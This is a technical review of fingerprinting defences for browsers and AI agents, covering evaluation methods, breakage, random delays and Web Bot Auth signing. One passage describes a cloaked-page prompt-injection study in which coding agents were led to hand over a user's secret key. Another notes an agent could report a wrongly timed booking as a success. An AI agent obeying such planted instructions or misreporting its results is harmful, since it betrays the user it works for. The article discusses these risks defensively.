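The tester first decides what to assume about the observer, including whether it knows which browsers or agents might be visiting, how many labelled visits it has and whether it can run the defence itself. It usually can, since anyone can download a browser or subscribe to an agent. A cautious tester assumes that the observer knows how the defence works but not its secrets, such as the seed for its noise.

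The tester then measures how well the observer identifies visitors under three conditions.

| Score | Observer trains on | Observer is tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Undefended visits | Undefended visits |
| Unprepared | Undefended visits | Defended visits |
| Adapted | Defended visits | Defended visits |

The tasks, the number of candidates and the length of the visits should stay the same throughout, because each affects the score. The results should include all three scores, along with the score for guessing and the number of defended visits the observer used to retrain.

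The unprepared score alone can make a useless defence look perfect. Suppose a site tries to identify which of two models is driving an agent. Model A always pauses for 2 seconds between actions, and model B for 4. The site averages ten pauses, answers "A" if the average is below 3 seconds and "B" otherwise, and is always right. The harness then adds 3 seconds to every pause. Model A now pauses for 5 seconds and model B for 7, so the site always answers "B" and is right half the time, no better than guessing. But the models' pauses still differ by 2 seconds, so after seeing some labelled sessions with the added delay, the site moves its threshold to 6 seconds and is always right again.

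A random delay does only slightly better. If the harness adds between 0 and 5 seconds, model A's pauses range from 2 to 7 seconds and model B's from 4 to 9. The old rule labels almost every session "B". Each model pauses for 4 to 7 seconds 60% of the time, so a pause in that range doesn't help a retrained site tell them apart. A shorter pause must come from A and a longer one from B. All ten pauses fall in the shared range in only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of sessions, and in those the site has to guess and is right half the time.

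| Defence | Baseline | Unprepared | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay of 3 seconds | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Random delay of 0 to 5 seconds | 100% | 50% | 99.7% |

The unprepared score still describes a tracker that has not noticed the defence or does not think adapting is worth the effort. A low adapted score might mean only that the tester had too little data or chose the wrong kind of classifier, so it is worth trying several kinds.

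### Defences that leave a mark

An adaptive observer can start by checking whether something has altered the fingerprint. *FP-Scanner* (Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2018) describes tests for values that would not occur together in an unaltered browser. Some compare the operating system named in the User-Agent header with the graphics hardware and fonts. Others trigger JavaScript errors, whose wording differs between browsers. To detect canvas noise, a script draws a picture with a transparent background and a particular shade of orange, then counts the pixels that do not match.

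The researchers tested FP-Scanner on 147 fingerprints. Seven kinds of defence had altered 137 of them, and the other ten were genuine. FP-Scanner classified all 147 correctly. Two fingerprinting scripts already in use classified only 45% correctly and missed all the canvas defences.

The samples were small, with six fingerprints from Firefox's protection and four from Brave, and the researchers seem to have set some thresholds using the same data they tested on. There were no false alarms on ten genuine fingerprints, but with so few, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. The study is good evidence that the defences of 2018 could be detected, but it provides little evidence of how reliably a tracker could detect them in real traffic.

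FP-Scanner could also recover some of the original values. When a defence misreported the browser or operating system, FP-Scanner always identified the true browser and operating system families. It often got the Windows version wrong and could only narrow down the browser version.

Detecting a defence does not always make its user easier to track. Vastel and colleagues argue that Firefox's protection and Brave had so many users that recognising them revealed less than the protections hid. By contrast, the extension Canvas Defender shifted the colours of every pixel by the same four random numbers, and kept those numbers until the user asked for new ones. There were 40⁴, or about 2.6 million, possible combinations, so the noise carried up to 21.3 bits of identifying information. A tracker could use it as an identifier on every site the person visited. Using a separate noise seed for each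 site avoids this problem.

The chance that one particular Chrome user of Canvas Defender, out of 21,000, shared a combination with somebody else is 0.8%. The paper gives this figure as the chance that any two of them shared one, but there would be about 86 matching pairs among 21,000 users. The paper's conclusion still holds, since about 99% of users would have had a unique combination.

### Contradictions in bot traffic

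Bots that alter their fingerprints to pass as people can reveal themselves in the same way. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought visits from 20 services that advertise realistic website traffic. They gave each service its own web address, so they knew which one had sent each of the 507,080 requests they recorded between September and November 2023. Two commercial detectors checked every request. DataDome missed 44.6% and BotD missed 52.9%, although the paper's abstract swaps these figures.

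The results depended heavily on the detector. One service got all of its 4,219 requests past BotD but only 11% past DataDome. Another got 10% past BotD and 75% past DataDome. A claim that a bot is undetectable therefore means little without the name of the detector.

The researchers then looked for contradictions, either between two attributes in one fingerprint or between an attribute's values on two visits from the same device. Real devices come in a limited number of configurations, and the altered fingerprints produced many more. Rules based on these contradictions cut DataDome's missed bot requests by 48.1% and BotD's by 45.0%. That would leave about 23% of all the bot requests undetected for DataDome and 29% for BotD.

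The rules also flagged 3.2% of real users' traffic. If bots that had already evaded the detector made up 2% of a site's remaining visits, and the rules caught 48% of them, about three quarters of the flagged visits would come from real users. The rules did not wrongly flag most of the privacy tools the researchers tried.

This study has rough equivalents of the unprepared and adapted scores but no baseline, because the researchers could not observe the same bots with unaltered fingerprints. It therefore cannot establish whether altering the fingerprints helped the bots overall. It does show that changes that get past one detector can give another detector a signal to look for. Similarly, Fayolle and colleagues found that stealth settings often made agents easier to detect.

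### The small-crowd problem

Datta, Lu and Tschantz (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Privacy Enhancing Technologies against Fingerprinting*, examined 15 tools advertised as protecting against fingerprinting. They compared six set-ups with and without each tool to see which attributes it changed. They then applied each tool's changes to about 16,000 real fingerprints from AmIUnique to estimate what a tracker would see if everyone used that tool.

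Most of the tools hid little identifying information. Chrome fingerprints in the sample had 13.0 bits of entropy without a defence, and Firefox fingerprints had 12.4. Thirteen of the tools left more than 11 bits, while Brave left 8.1 and Tor Browser 4.8. These estimates mostly favour the tools, because the researchers generally assumed that a tracker could learn nothing from an altered attribute.

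Some tools also added contradictions to the fingerprint. HideMyFootprint, a Chrome extension, could make one attribute show Windows while another showed Linux. Privacy Badger, which blocks trackers and does not claim to hide fingerprints, sent a "Do Not Track" request in its headers but did not set the matching JavaScript value. That unusual combination could have singled out its users. Its developers fixed the mismatch after the researchers told them.

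Even a tool without contradictions can expose its users if it is rare. If a share u of browsers use the tool, recognising it gives the tracker −log₂ u bits. If the tool removes r bits from the rest of the fingerprint, it enlarges a typical user's anonymity set only when

u > 2⁻ʳ.

Datta and colleagues estimated that Tor Browser removed 7.6 bits of identifying information, so about one browser in 190 would have to use it. Brave removed 4.9 bits and would need about one in 30. HideMyFootprint removed 1.2 bits and would need 43% of all browsers, but it had only 177 users.

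These thresholds are rough and probably too high, because a sample of a few thousand browsers limits how many bits a tool can appear to remove. The rule also measures only one fingerprint at a time, so it leaves out any protection a tool gives by changing its values between sites.

To estimate the effect of small crowds directly, the researchers drew random samples of fingerprints, each the size of a tool's actual user base.

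| Tool | Users in December 2017 | Unique if the whole sample used it | Unique among its own users |
|---|---|---|---|
| HideMyFootprint | 177 | 49.7% | 90.1% |
| TotalSpoof | 265 | 74.7% | 88.9% |
| Blend In | 858 | 74.7% | 77.7% |

TotalSpoof and Blend In alter the same attributes in the same way, so the difference between them comes from their number of users.

Entropy alone would overstate the protection here. It falls from 11.8 bits to 7.3 when HideMyFootprint's crowd shrinks to 177 people, but a tracker could still tell nearly all of them apart, because 177 browsers can have at most 7.5 bits. In a population of one million, recognising the tool would give the tracker another 12.5 bits, for a total of 19.8, almost the 19.9 needed to single out one browser.

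The paper's results are less reliable for tools with more users. Canvas Defender for Firefox left 48.3% of the whole sample unique, but only 25.2% of a crowd the size of its 5,274 users. Removing people from a crowd should not lower the share who are unique, because anyone who was unique before remains so. Most likely, the simulation sometimes drew the same fingerprint twice. If so, the figures in the last column of the table are slightly too low, and the small-crowd problem is worse than reported.

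A popular tool can also split its users into small groups by offering many settings. Suppose a million people use an ad blocker with 20 optional filter lists, and each person turns each list on or off at random. There are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about one per person. *Double-Edged Shield* (El Hajj Chehade, Stock and Troncoso, 2025) examines this risk in customised ad blockers. Vastel and colleagues recommend giving every user of a tool the same defence settings. They also think a widely used tool that changes a few attributes may be better than a rare one that changes many.

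### Canvas noise in current browsers

The studies from 2018 tested old versions of Brave and Firefox, so their scores do not apply to the canvas protections in those browsers today. Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2025) studied canvas fingerprinting on real websites and documented techniques for bypassing the protections in some modern browsers. Trackers are therefore already adapting, but a list of their techniques does not measure how often they succeed.

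The three-score test would require labelled visits from the same browsers with canvas noise on and off, and a tracker retrained on the noisy visits. The retrained tracker should be free to ignore the canvas. If it could still link most visits using other attributes, the noise would have disrupted the canvas reading without preventing much tracking. It is unclear whether anyone has published all three scores for a current browser.

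### Random delays between an agent's actions

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two defences to stop a site from recognising the model behind an agent, one of which added a random delay between actions. Their classifier, which distinguishes between 14 models, had a baseline macro F1 of 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the task set. Its score fell sharply as they increased the maximum delay, but retraining it on delayed sessions recovered most of the loss on all four task sets.

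They also measured how much each feature contributed to the classifier's predictions before and after retraining it on sessions with five-second delays. The original classifier relied mainly on timing. The retrained one gave more weight to how widely the clicks were spread across the screen, how many were on links, and how often the agent pressed keys such as Enter and Tab instead of typing characters.

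The added delay also left some timing information intact. If the delay is independent of the model's own pause, the variance of the total gap is the sum of their variances, so a model with irregular pauses still produces more variable gaps than one with steady pauses.

The limits of this defence follow from how information adds up. Let M be the model, T the timing of its actions and A the actions themselves. The information that a session gives about the model is

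I(M; T, A) = I(M; A) + I(M; T | A).

Delays that do not change the agent's actions can reduce only the last term. Even if they reduced it to zero, the site would still have the information in the actions.

In the team's comparison of two inference engines, a classifier trained on three models running on both engines scored 0.94 to 0.97 with all the features and 0.71 to 0.74 with the actions alone. Guessing would have scored about 0.33. Hiding the timing completely would therefore have made these models noticeably harder to recognise, but the site would still have been right far more often than by chance.

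In the delay experiment, the classifier was retrained on sessions with the same delays as the test sessions. This is a reasonable assumption if the delay is part of a product that the site can run itself. A private harness that kept changing its delays would be harder to prepare for. Delays also make every task slower.

### Giving every model the same procedure

As their other defence, the researchers tried to make four open-weight models act more alike by giving them a fixed procedure for shopping on Amazon. The models were to begin with one short search, inspect the relevant results in the order shown, check the requirements on the product pages and avoid unnecessary return visits. They were to take one action at a time and stop once the best product was in the basket. All four ran in the Browser Use harness.

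| Classifier trained on | F1, original instructions | F1, fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Fixed procedure | – | 0.955 |
| Half of each | 0.889 | 0.910 |

The procedure did not protect the models from a classifier that had adapted to it. That classifier scored 0.955, slightly higher than the score without the procedure. The unprepared classifier scored 0.443, which was a 71% reduction in its advantage over guessing, since guessing would score about 0.25. One possible reason the adapted classifier's score rose is that the procedure also made each model's own sessions more alike, so the remaining differences between models were more consistent.

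The classifier trained on both kinds of session did well on each, so a site would not need to know whether a visiting agent was following the procedure. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a secret or changing procedure could force an observer to collect more data, but they did not test this.

The experiment covered only four models, one set of tasks and one harness. It also depended on the models following the instructions, but some agents in the *FP-Agent* study kept pasting text when told to type. A harness could standardise the timing, the click positions and the order of actions without relying on the model. The researchers did not test such a harness, so it is unclear how much it would hide.

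### Noise on device values and noise on timing

Canvas noise and random delays have different effects because they interfere with different kinds of identification. A tracker can use canvas readings to link a browser's visits to two sites only if the readings match. *Visual Demonstration of Canvas Anti-Fingerprinting* explains that noise breaks this match, and retraining does not restore it if each site has its own secret seed. The tracker must then rely on the browser's other attributes or use the noise itself to place the visitor in a smaller group.

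To recognise a model, a site only has to decide which known model a session most resembles, so no two visits need to match. It can run each model many times with the defence switched on to find out which differences remain. Random delays do not hide the model's clicks, key presses or route through the site. Hiding those would require changing what the agent does, which could interfere with the task.

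## Measuring what a defence costs the page and the task

Pages need many of the same values that identify a browser, so a defence that hides or changes them can stop a page from working. Page utility is how much of a page's normal function remains for a visitor with the defence on. Breakage is the damage the defence does to a page's function or appearance.

### Putting a number on breakage

Testers can measure four kinds of loss.

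| Loss | What to record |
|---|---|
| Failed functions | Tasks, such as logging in or paying, that work only with the defence off |
| Visible changes | The share of the picture on screen that differs |
| Speed | Extra seconds to load a page or finish a task |
| Challenges and refusals | Extra puzzles, error pages and blocked visits |

Pages sometimes fail without any defence, so a tester should try each function with the defence on and with it off. Suppose that, of 200 functions, 180 work both times, 10 work only with the defence off, 4 work only with it on, and 6 never work. The defence probably didn't repair those 4, so they give an estimate of how many of the 10 failed by chance. The estimated breakage is therefore (10 − 4)/200, or 3%, rather than the 5% from counting all 10.

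The easiest tests to run are automatic. A program loads each page with the defence on and off, takes screenshots and counts the pixels that differ. It can cover thousands of pages, but a "Pay" button that no longer responds looks the same in a screenshot as one that works.

Automatic tests also miss pages that a program cannot easily reach. *Beyond the Crawl* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic, 2025) found that crawlers miss many fingerprinting sites, mainly because they cannot log in, get past bot detection or trigger scripts that run only after a particular action. The same obstacles would hide breakage in a shop's checkout or a bank's payment form. If a site refuses automated browsers, the program may receive the same error page with and without the defence and record no breakage.

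### PriVaricator

In *PriVaricator*, Nikiforakis, Joosen and Livshits (2015) made an early attempt to limit both tracking and page breakage. They modified Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, to misreport its plugin list and the sizes of page elements, which scripts measure to detect fonts.

Three settings controlled the noise: how many sizes a page could measure before the browser began returning false sizes, the probability that each later size would be false, and the probability of hiding each plugin. A false size could be zero, a random number from 0 to 100, or the true size with up to 5% noise.

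A defence that gives false answers only after repeated reads leaves most ordinary scripts unaffected. In a crawl of 10,000 popular sites, 82.3% of scripts never read an element's height, and only 1.87% did so more than 50 times. But the number of reads alone cannot separate fingerprinting scripts from other pages. Five fingerprinting scripts read heights between 27 and 197 times each, while the German news site Spiegel did so about 149,000 times.

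To test the protection, the researchers tried 11 values of each setting, which gave 1,331 combinations. They visited four fingerprinting services once with each combination and recorded the identifier each service produced.

| Service | Visits with a unique identifier |
|---|---|
| BlueCava | 96.3% |
| Coinbase | 78.8% |
| fingerprintjs | 78.4% |
| PetPortal | 37.8% |

More noise did not always give more protection. PetPortal failed to recognise the browser only when between 10% and 60% of the sizes were false. Above 60%, nearly every font probably appeared to be installed, so the font list stopped changing between visits. The fingerprintjs library did not measure fonts, and it failed to recognise the browser only when the browser hid some but not all of its plugins.

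The researchers then measured breakage with 48 combinations of the first two settings that had worked against all four services. An automated browser opened the home page of each of the 1,000 most popular sites, waited 25 seconds and took a screenshot. It also took five extra screenshots of each page without the defence, and the comparison ignored any area that differed among those five, such as an advert or a rotating picture. The table shows the share of pixels that differed, averaged over all the sites. The lowest and highest figures come from different combinations of settings.

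| False size | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number from 0 to 100 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Zero | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| True size with up to 5% of noise | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

When the researchers left out pages that changed a lot on their own, the mean difference under 5% noise rose to 0.7%. This figure is hard to interpret because it could mean that 7 pages in 1,000 changed completely or that every page changed slightly. They therefore looked at the 100 screenshots with the largest differences under 5% noise, and attributed only eight of the differences to the defence. Most of the others came from survey pop-ups, missing adverts and other ordinary variation.

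The researchers concluded that the true damage might be as little as a tenth of the measured figure. This is reasonable for visible changes, but the screenshots could not reveal functions that failed without changing how the page looked. Their only test of functions was to click a few links on each of the ten sites that measured elements most often, and all ten were usable. They measured no slowdown in three standard speed tests.

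The protection and breakage tests also used different settings. In the breakage test, the browser hid no plugins, because the researchers expected popular home pages to look the same without them. But fingerprintjs could recognise the browser whenever it hid no plugins, so the paper does not report breakage for any complete configuration that worked against all four services.

The four services had not adapted to the defence either. Nikiforakis and colleagues acknowledge that a tracker could detect the noise or average it out by repeating a measurement. They suggest that the browser could reuse each false answer until the session ends, which would have much the same effect as the seeded noise in today's browsers.

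### Rating breakage by hand

People can find failures that screenshots miss. In *Fingerprinting the Fingerprinters*, Iqbal, Englehardt and Shafiq (2020) trained a classifier, FP-Inspector, to find fingerprinting scripts, then tested four ways for a browser to respond to them. They used 50 randomly chosen sites with fingerprinting scripts and 11 sites that bug reports listed as broken by Firefox's fingerprinting defences.

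Two reviewers opened each site in Firefox with and without each defence, keeping Firefox's own protections off so that these could not affect the result. They spent a few minutes scrolling and using the site's obvious functions. They rated breakage as major if a core function such as login, search or page navigation failed, and as minor if only a secondary function such as comments or social media buttons failed. They did not count missing adverts as breakage.

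| Defence | What the browser does | Major | Minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket restriction | Returns an error to any script that uses an interface known for fingerprinting | 48.4% | 19.7% | 68.0% |
| Request blocking | Refuses to load scripts from domains where FP-Inspector found fingerprinting | 44.3% | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| Hybrid | Blocks those scripts if they come from third parties and restricts the site's own | 38.5% | 8.2% | 46.7% |
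| Targeted restriction | Returns an error only to scripts from those domains | 24.6% | 5.7% | 30.3% |

Blanket restriction broke more sites than request blocking, probably because it also affected scripts that used the same interfaces for ordinary purposes. Targeted restriction broke the fewest, but it still lets third-party scripts load, so their servers receive the visitor's IP address and headers. The hybrid prevents this, but it broke more sites than targeted restriction.

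Pages most often broke because an essential function depended on the fingerprinting code. On the job site Freelancer, for example, the registration page was blank when the browser restricted a fingerprinting script.

The reviewers gave the same rating in 87.7% of 244 cases. If each had assigned the three ratings at random, at the average rates in the table, they would have agreed in about 42% of cases. The ratings are therefore fairly consistent, but they cannot support fine distinctions such as the one between request blocking and the hybrid, which differ by only two sites.

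These sites were also unusually likely to break. Targeted restriction broke between 15% and 37% of the other 50 sites, depending on how many of the 11 known problem sites were among the failures. Iqbal and colleagues found fingerprinting scripts on 10.2% of the 100,000 most popular sites, so the defence might break roughly 1.5% to 4% of popular sites. The share could be higher, because the defence restricts whole domains and would also affect sites that load harmless scripts from them.

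The two restriction methods returned errors instead of plausible values. Many pages would handle plausible values better, so the results are weak evidence of the breakage that noise or rounding would cause.

### What bug reports add

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from browser makers. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) gives the number of reported site compatibility problems as 500, down from 1,100 in the first quarter of 2025. The drop is encouraging, but the count covers Firefox's tracking protection in general, not just its fingerprinting defences. It also leaves out people who switch browsers or turn off the protection without reporting a problem.

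A few shared components can cause much of the breakage. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q1* (2025), cookie-consent tools caused almost half of all site breakage when Firefox's tracking protection blocked them. Mozilla worked with Disconnect to unblock some of these tools, and many sites began to work again. Firefox also began letting users load certain blocked content, such as Instagram posts, so that pages with gaps would not seem broken.

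Blocking a whole fingerprinting script is risky because, as *Byte by Byte* (2025) found, these scripts typically serve several purposes. The paper describes ByteDefender, a system that looks for fingerprinting in individual functions before they run, so that a browser could block one function and let the rest of the script run. ByteDefender detected 96.9% of fingerprinting scripts, and 92.1% of the scripts it flagged were fingerprinting scripts. These figures don't measure breakage, and a page like Freelancer's could still fail if registration depended on the blocked function.

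Dataconomy reports that Firefox users can turn off the newer fingerprinting protections for an individual site that doesn't work. This limits the harm, but only for users who realise that the protections are causing the problem.

### Which features suffer

**Image editors.** Firefox 145 added noise to an image only when a site read the image data back, so pictures looked normal on screen. An online editor may have to read the pixels to apply a filter or save the result, and the noise could end up in the saved file. It wouldn't be noticeable in a photograph, but a tool that selects every pixel of exactly one colour could miss the altered ones.

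Many pages measure text before laying it out. If the browser understates an element's size, the page may put it in a container that is too small and cut off part of it. A 5% error on a 600-pixel-wide menu is 30 pixels, which could push the last item onto a second line. Restricting fonts can have a similar effect, because the replacement font may be wider.

Rounding down the window size leaves less space for the page. Rounding a page area of 1,390 × 890 pixels down to 1,200 × 800, for example, would remove 22% of it. Many sites also switch to a phone layout below a certain width, so a small reduction can change the whole page.

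Browsers have taken the time zone from the operating system since the first JavaScript standard in 1997, as Laperdrix and colleagues describe. If a browser reported UTC to everyone, a calendar could show a 3 pm winter meeting in Paris as 2 pm, so Firefox still reports the real time zone.

A game that draws 60 frames a second has about 17 milliseconds for each. Many games calculate how far an object should move from the time since the last frame. If the browser rounded its clock to 100 milliseconds, the game would get the same time for about six frames in a row. An object that should move 10 pixels per frame would stand still and then jump about 60 pixels. Rounding to one millisecond would cause much smaller errors.

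A test on news home pages could miss all four problems, so a defence that ruins every image editor could appear harmless. Testers should choose pages that use the feature the defence changes, then estimate how common such pages are.

### When the visitor is an agent

An agent's user may never see the page, so the measures that matter are whether the agent completes the task correctly, how long it takes and what it costs.

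An agent can finish a task and still get it wrong. In the experiment by Lugoloobi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 finished all 75 questions in one test set but answered only 65% correctly. Testers therefore have to check whether the result is correct. They also have to run the same agent on the same tasks without the defence, because agents often fail even then.

Extra steps can also cost money. The five models that ran on outside servers in that experiment cost $2,890 for 5,250 sessions, or about 55 cents per session. If a defence made an agent take a fifth more steps, and the cost rose in proportion, each session would cost about 11 cents more.

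Agents that read screenshots depend on how the page looks. A smaller page area shows them less at a time, so they may need to scroll more and call the model more often. A page 5,400 pixels long fits into six screens that are 900 pixels high, but needs seven if they are 800 pixels high. A menu that wraps onto a second line could also lead the agent to click in the wrong place.

Changes in appearance matter less to agents that read page code than to those that work from screenshots, but noise in position measurements may still affect them. Some harnesses might find a button's position by running a script in the page. With 5% noise, a coordinate of 1,000 pixels could be off by 50, enough to miss many buttons. A harness that gets positions directly from the browser might avoid this error. Blocking a script can harm both kinds of agent, because a form that needs the script to load will be missing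 from both the screen and the page code.

Some errors are more serious when an agent does the browsing. A person may notice that a regular 3 pm meeting is shown as 2 pm, but an agent could accept the displayed time, book a train to match and report success.

### The cost of random delays

The time cost of random delays is easy to estimate. Suppose a harness adds a delay of between 0 and 5 seconds to each of 40 actions, with every length equally likely. The average delay is 2.5 seconds, so the expected total is

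40 × 2.5 = 100 seconds.

The total delay varies little from task to task. Each delay has a standard deviation of 5/√12, or about 1.4 seconds, so the total of 40 independent delays has a standard deviation of 1.4 × √40 ≈ 9 seconds. About 95% of tasks would therefore take between 82 and 118 seconds longer.

The agents that Wang and colleagues tested typically finished within three minutes. An extra 100 seconds would lengthen a three-minute task by 56% and a two-minute task by 83%. That is a long delay for a defence that a site can largely overcome by retraining its classifier.

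Delays can also make a task fail. An added delay of 100 seconds would push a task that normally took three and a half minutes past the five-minute limit that Lugoloobi and colleagues set. Real sites have time limits too, such as a checkout that holds a ticket for only a few minutes.

No published study seems to have measured both how much a defence hides about an agent and how much it harms the agent's work. Lugoloobi and colleagues report how random delays and a fixed shopping procedure affected their classifier, but not how either affected the agents' success. The procedure could plausibly help some models by keeping them on task, or slow them down by allowing only one action at a time. The breakage tests from 2015 and 2020 covered only human use of web pages.

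### Plotting protection against breakage

A simple way to compare defences is to plot identifiability against breakage, where lower is better for both. Identifiability should be the observer's score after the observer has adapted to the defence.

Defence B dominates defence A if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. With I for identifiability and C for breakage, this means

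I(B) ≤ I(A) and C(B) ≤ C(A), with at least one of the two strictly lower.

A tester can discard any defence that another one dominates. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Defence | Visits linked after adapting | Functions broken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0% | Keep |
| Fresh noise | 88% | 3% | Discard, since seeded noise is better on both |
| Seeded noise | 55% | 2% | Keep |
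| Uniform values | 30% | 6% | Keep |
| Blocking | 35% | 20% | Discard, since uniform values are better on both |

The chart doesn't show which of the three remaining defences is best, because each does better on one measure and worse on the other. Developers of a browser for the general public might accept no more than 3% breakage and use seeded noise, while developers of one for people under surveillance might accept 6% to make linking harder.

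The PriVaricator results allow a comparison of how well each defence disrupts fingerprinting and how much it changes the page. Nikiforakis and colleagues report that all three types of false size had similar effects on the fingerprinting services, but 5% noise caused the least visible change, which is a good reason to discard the other two. The FP-Inspector test doesn't allow this comparison, because the researchers measured breakage but not how well trackers could link visits under each defence.

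Both measurements should use the same version and settings of a defence, which PriVaricator's did not. The chart should also show the uncertainty in each point, so that readers don't rule out a defence because of a difference of two sites out of 61.

For agents, the breakage axis should show the loss in task success, with separate charts for added time and cost. Identifiability should also be charted separately for each thing a site might learn, such as the product, the model or the user.

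## Deciding whether an agent should be recognisable

Site operators often have good reasons to recognise an agent, and its user may have equally good reasons not to want it recognised. These interests conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can reveal its maker without revealing its user.

### Why sites want to recognise agents

A site operator can't enforce access rules without knowing who is visiting. Operators traditionally set these rules in robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site bots should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and Fayolle and colleagues note that browsing agents often ignore the file.

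Recognising agents also helps sites prevent fraud. Criminals use automation to try out stolen passwords and to buy up tickets for resale, and a shop that can't tell their bots from a customer's agent may refuse both. Recognising the product isn't enough to rule out fraud, since a criminal can use the same agent as an honest customer.

Some sites want to charge AI bots for content, which Cloudflare's "pay per crawl" service lets them do. Wang and colleagues note that a site has to detect a bot before billing it. Bots also use bandwidth without bringing in the advertising income that human visitors do.

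The last reason is accountability. If an agent orders 40 kettles instead of 4, the shop can find the customer through the account. If the same software fault affects thousands of customers, the shop needs to reach the agent's provider.

### Why users may want their agents to blend in

Recognising an agent makes its user easier to track and lets a site treat that user differently, for example by refusing the visit or showing higher prices. A shop has a commercial motive to do this if agents skip its advertisements and suggested extras. Refusing all agents would most harm people who rely on one because they find the site difficult to use themselves.

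A hostile site can go further and show agents a different page. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how a site could send a harmless page to people and ordinary security scanners, but send agents a page with instructions meant to make them act against their users. If the agent also finished its task, the user might never find out. Uniform fingerprints help the attacker because one rule can recognise every copy of an agent. Providers that publish their agents' details make recognition easier still.

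Zychlinski tested the idea with a documentation page that asked agents for a secret key stored on the user's computer. The coding tool Cursor fell for it with each of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test covered only one page and one tool, and the paper doesn't give the number of attempts. The result is evidence that agents in 2025 could be vulnerable to such pages, but it doesn't show how common the pages are or how current agents would respond.

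The randomised fingerprints that Zychlinski suggests would be a weak defence, because they can contain contradictions that reveal the agent. The other suggestions are more promising because they work even if the site recognises the agent. A provider can treat everything on a page as untrusted, and separate the part of the agent that reads pages from the part that makes plans and holds privileges. Security firms can also visit suspicious sites with browsers that resemble agents to look for hidden versions of a page.

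The risk is still a reason for an agent to declare as little as possible. The provider's name is enough for most access rules, and adding the model's name would mainly help the kind of attacker that Lugoloobi and colleagues warn about.

### How an agent signs a request

An agent can declare its identity instead of leaving sites to infer it. Older ways of doing this are unreliable because anyone can copy a User-Agent header, and an IP address rented from a cloud company may reveal little about who is using it. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that uses digital signatures instead. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, which TinyFish's *Web Bot Auth Signs the Sender* identifies as RFC 9421, an approved standard for signing parts of a web request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the version for bots.

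The agent's provider creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone can check one with the public key.

1. The agent assembles a short text, m. It contains the shop's host name, the address where the provider publishes its keys, the times at which the signature was created and will expire, a code identifying the public key, and the label "web-bot-auth".
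2. The agent uses the private key to calculate the signature, σ = Sign(private key, m). It adds three headers to the request: the signature, a list of what it covers, and the provider's address.
3. The shop fetches the provider's public keys from a standard location at that address and picks the one that matches the code. It can keep the key for later requests.
4. The shop rebuilds m from the request it received and calculates Verify(public key, m, σ). The check fails if anyone has changed a signed part, such as the host name or expiry time.

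If the check succeeds, the shop knows that someone holding a key published at agent.example signed the text. It does not know whether the agent is harmless, who operates it or whether anyone authorised the request. A criminal can register a domain, publish a key and produce valid signatures. The shop can still record how visitors using that domain's keys behave, and limit or block them. A provider with a bad record can start again at a new domain. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest providers that want sites to recognise them.

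Someone who obtains a signed request may also be able to reuse its signature. If the signature covers only the host name, it works for any page and any action on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can limit reuse further by also signing the page's address and the type of request. To protect the contents of an order form, it must also add and sign a digest, a short code calculated from those contents.

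The site has to store each key together with the address it came from. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key at one address, sign a request with it and name another company's address in the header. A site that looked up only the key would accept the signature and attribute the request to the wrong company.

### Status and adoption in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is still being standardised. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026 to replace their earlier individual draft. The group had aimed to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which a provider can state its agent's purpose and how many requests to expect.

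OpenAI already signs requests from its cloud browser, and Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites it protects. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026, so many sites could accept signed agents without building anything themselves. Cloudflare recommends that signatures expire after about a minute, far sooner than the draft's limit. The share of agent visits that carry a signature is unclear.

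### Why unsigned agents remain a problem

Signing is voluntary, so an unsigned request may come from a person, a crawler or an agent whose provider chose not to sign. A site can ask for a signature, but if it refuses every unsigned request, it will also shut out people.

Signing an agent's visits may also reduce its access to sites. Suppose sites detect and refuse 30% of its unsigned visits. Signing then improves access only if sites admit more than 70% of its signed visits. In the test of Cloudflare's free controls, the only agent fully blocked was Manus, which probably identified itself. Sites that want agents to declare themselves honestly therefore have to give declared agents some advantage, such as fewer challenges or higher limits.

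When only some agents sign, the rest can even become harder to find. The earlier detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. On a site where agents make 500 of 100,000 visits, about 33% of its flags are correct. If half the agents sign and the site removes them from the test, the detector flags about 248 of the remaining agents and still flags 995 people, so only 20% of its flags are correct.

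### Does a signature name the provider or the user?

Under Web Bot Auth, a signature identifies the provider. If every customer's agent uses the same key and address, the signature reveals the product but not which customer is using it. If the provider gave each customer a separate key, the key's identifier would be the same on every site, and trackers could use it to follow the customer across sites.

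Requests from local agents are harder to sign. A provider that put one private key in every copy of a browser extension would risk someone extracting it. Giving each copy its own key would avoid that risk but make each copy identifiable. The provider could instead sign each request on its own servers, but it would then learn which sites its customers visit. Cloud agents avoid this choice because the provider's machines already make the requests.

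A request can carry several signatures, so the company that hosts a browser and the company that makes the agent could each add one, and the site would check them separately. Valid signatures would not prove that the user approved the action, because the protocol does not cover users' identities or their permission.

### Proving a property without a name

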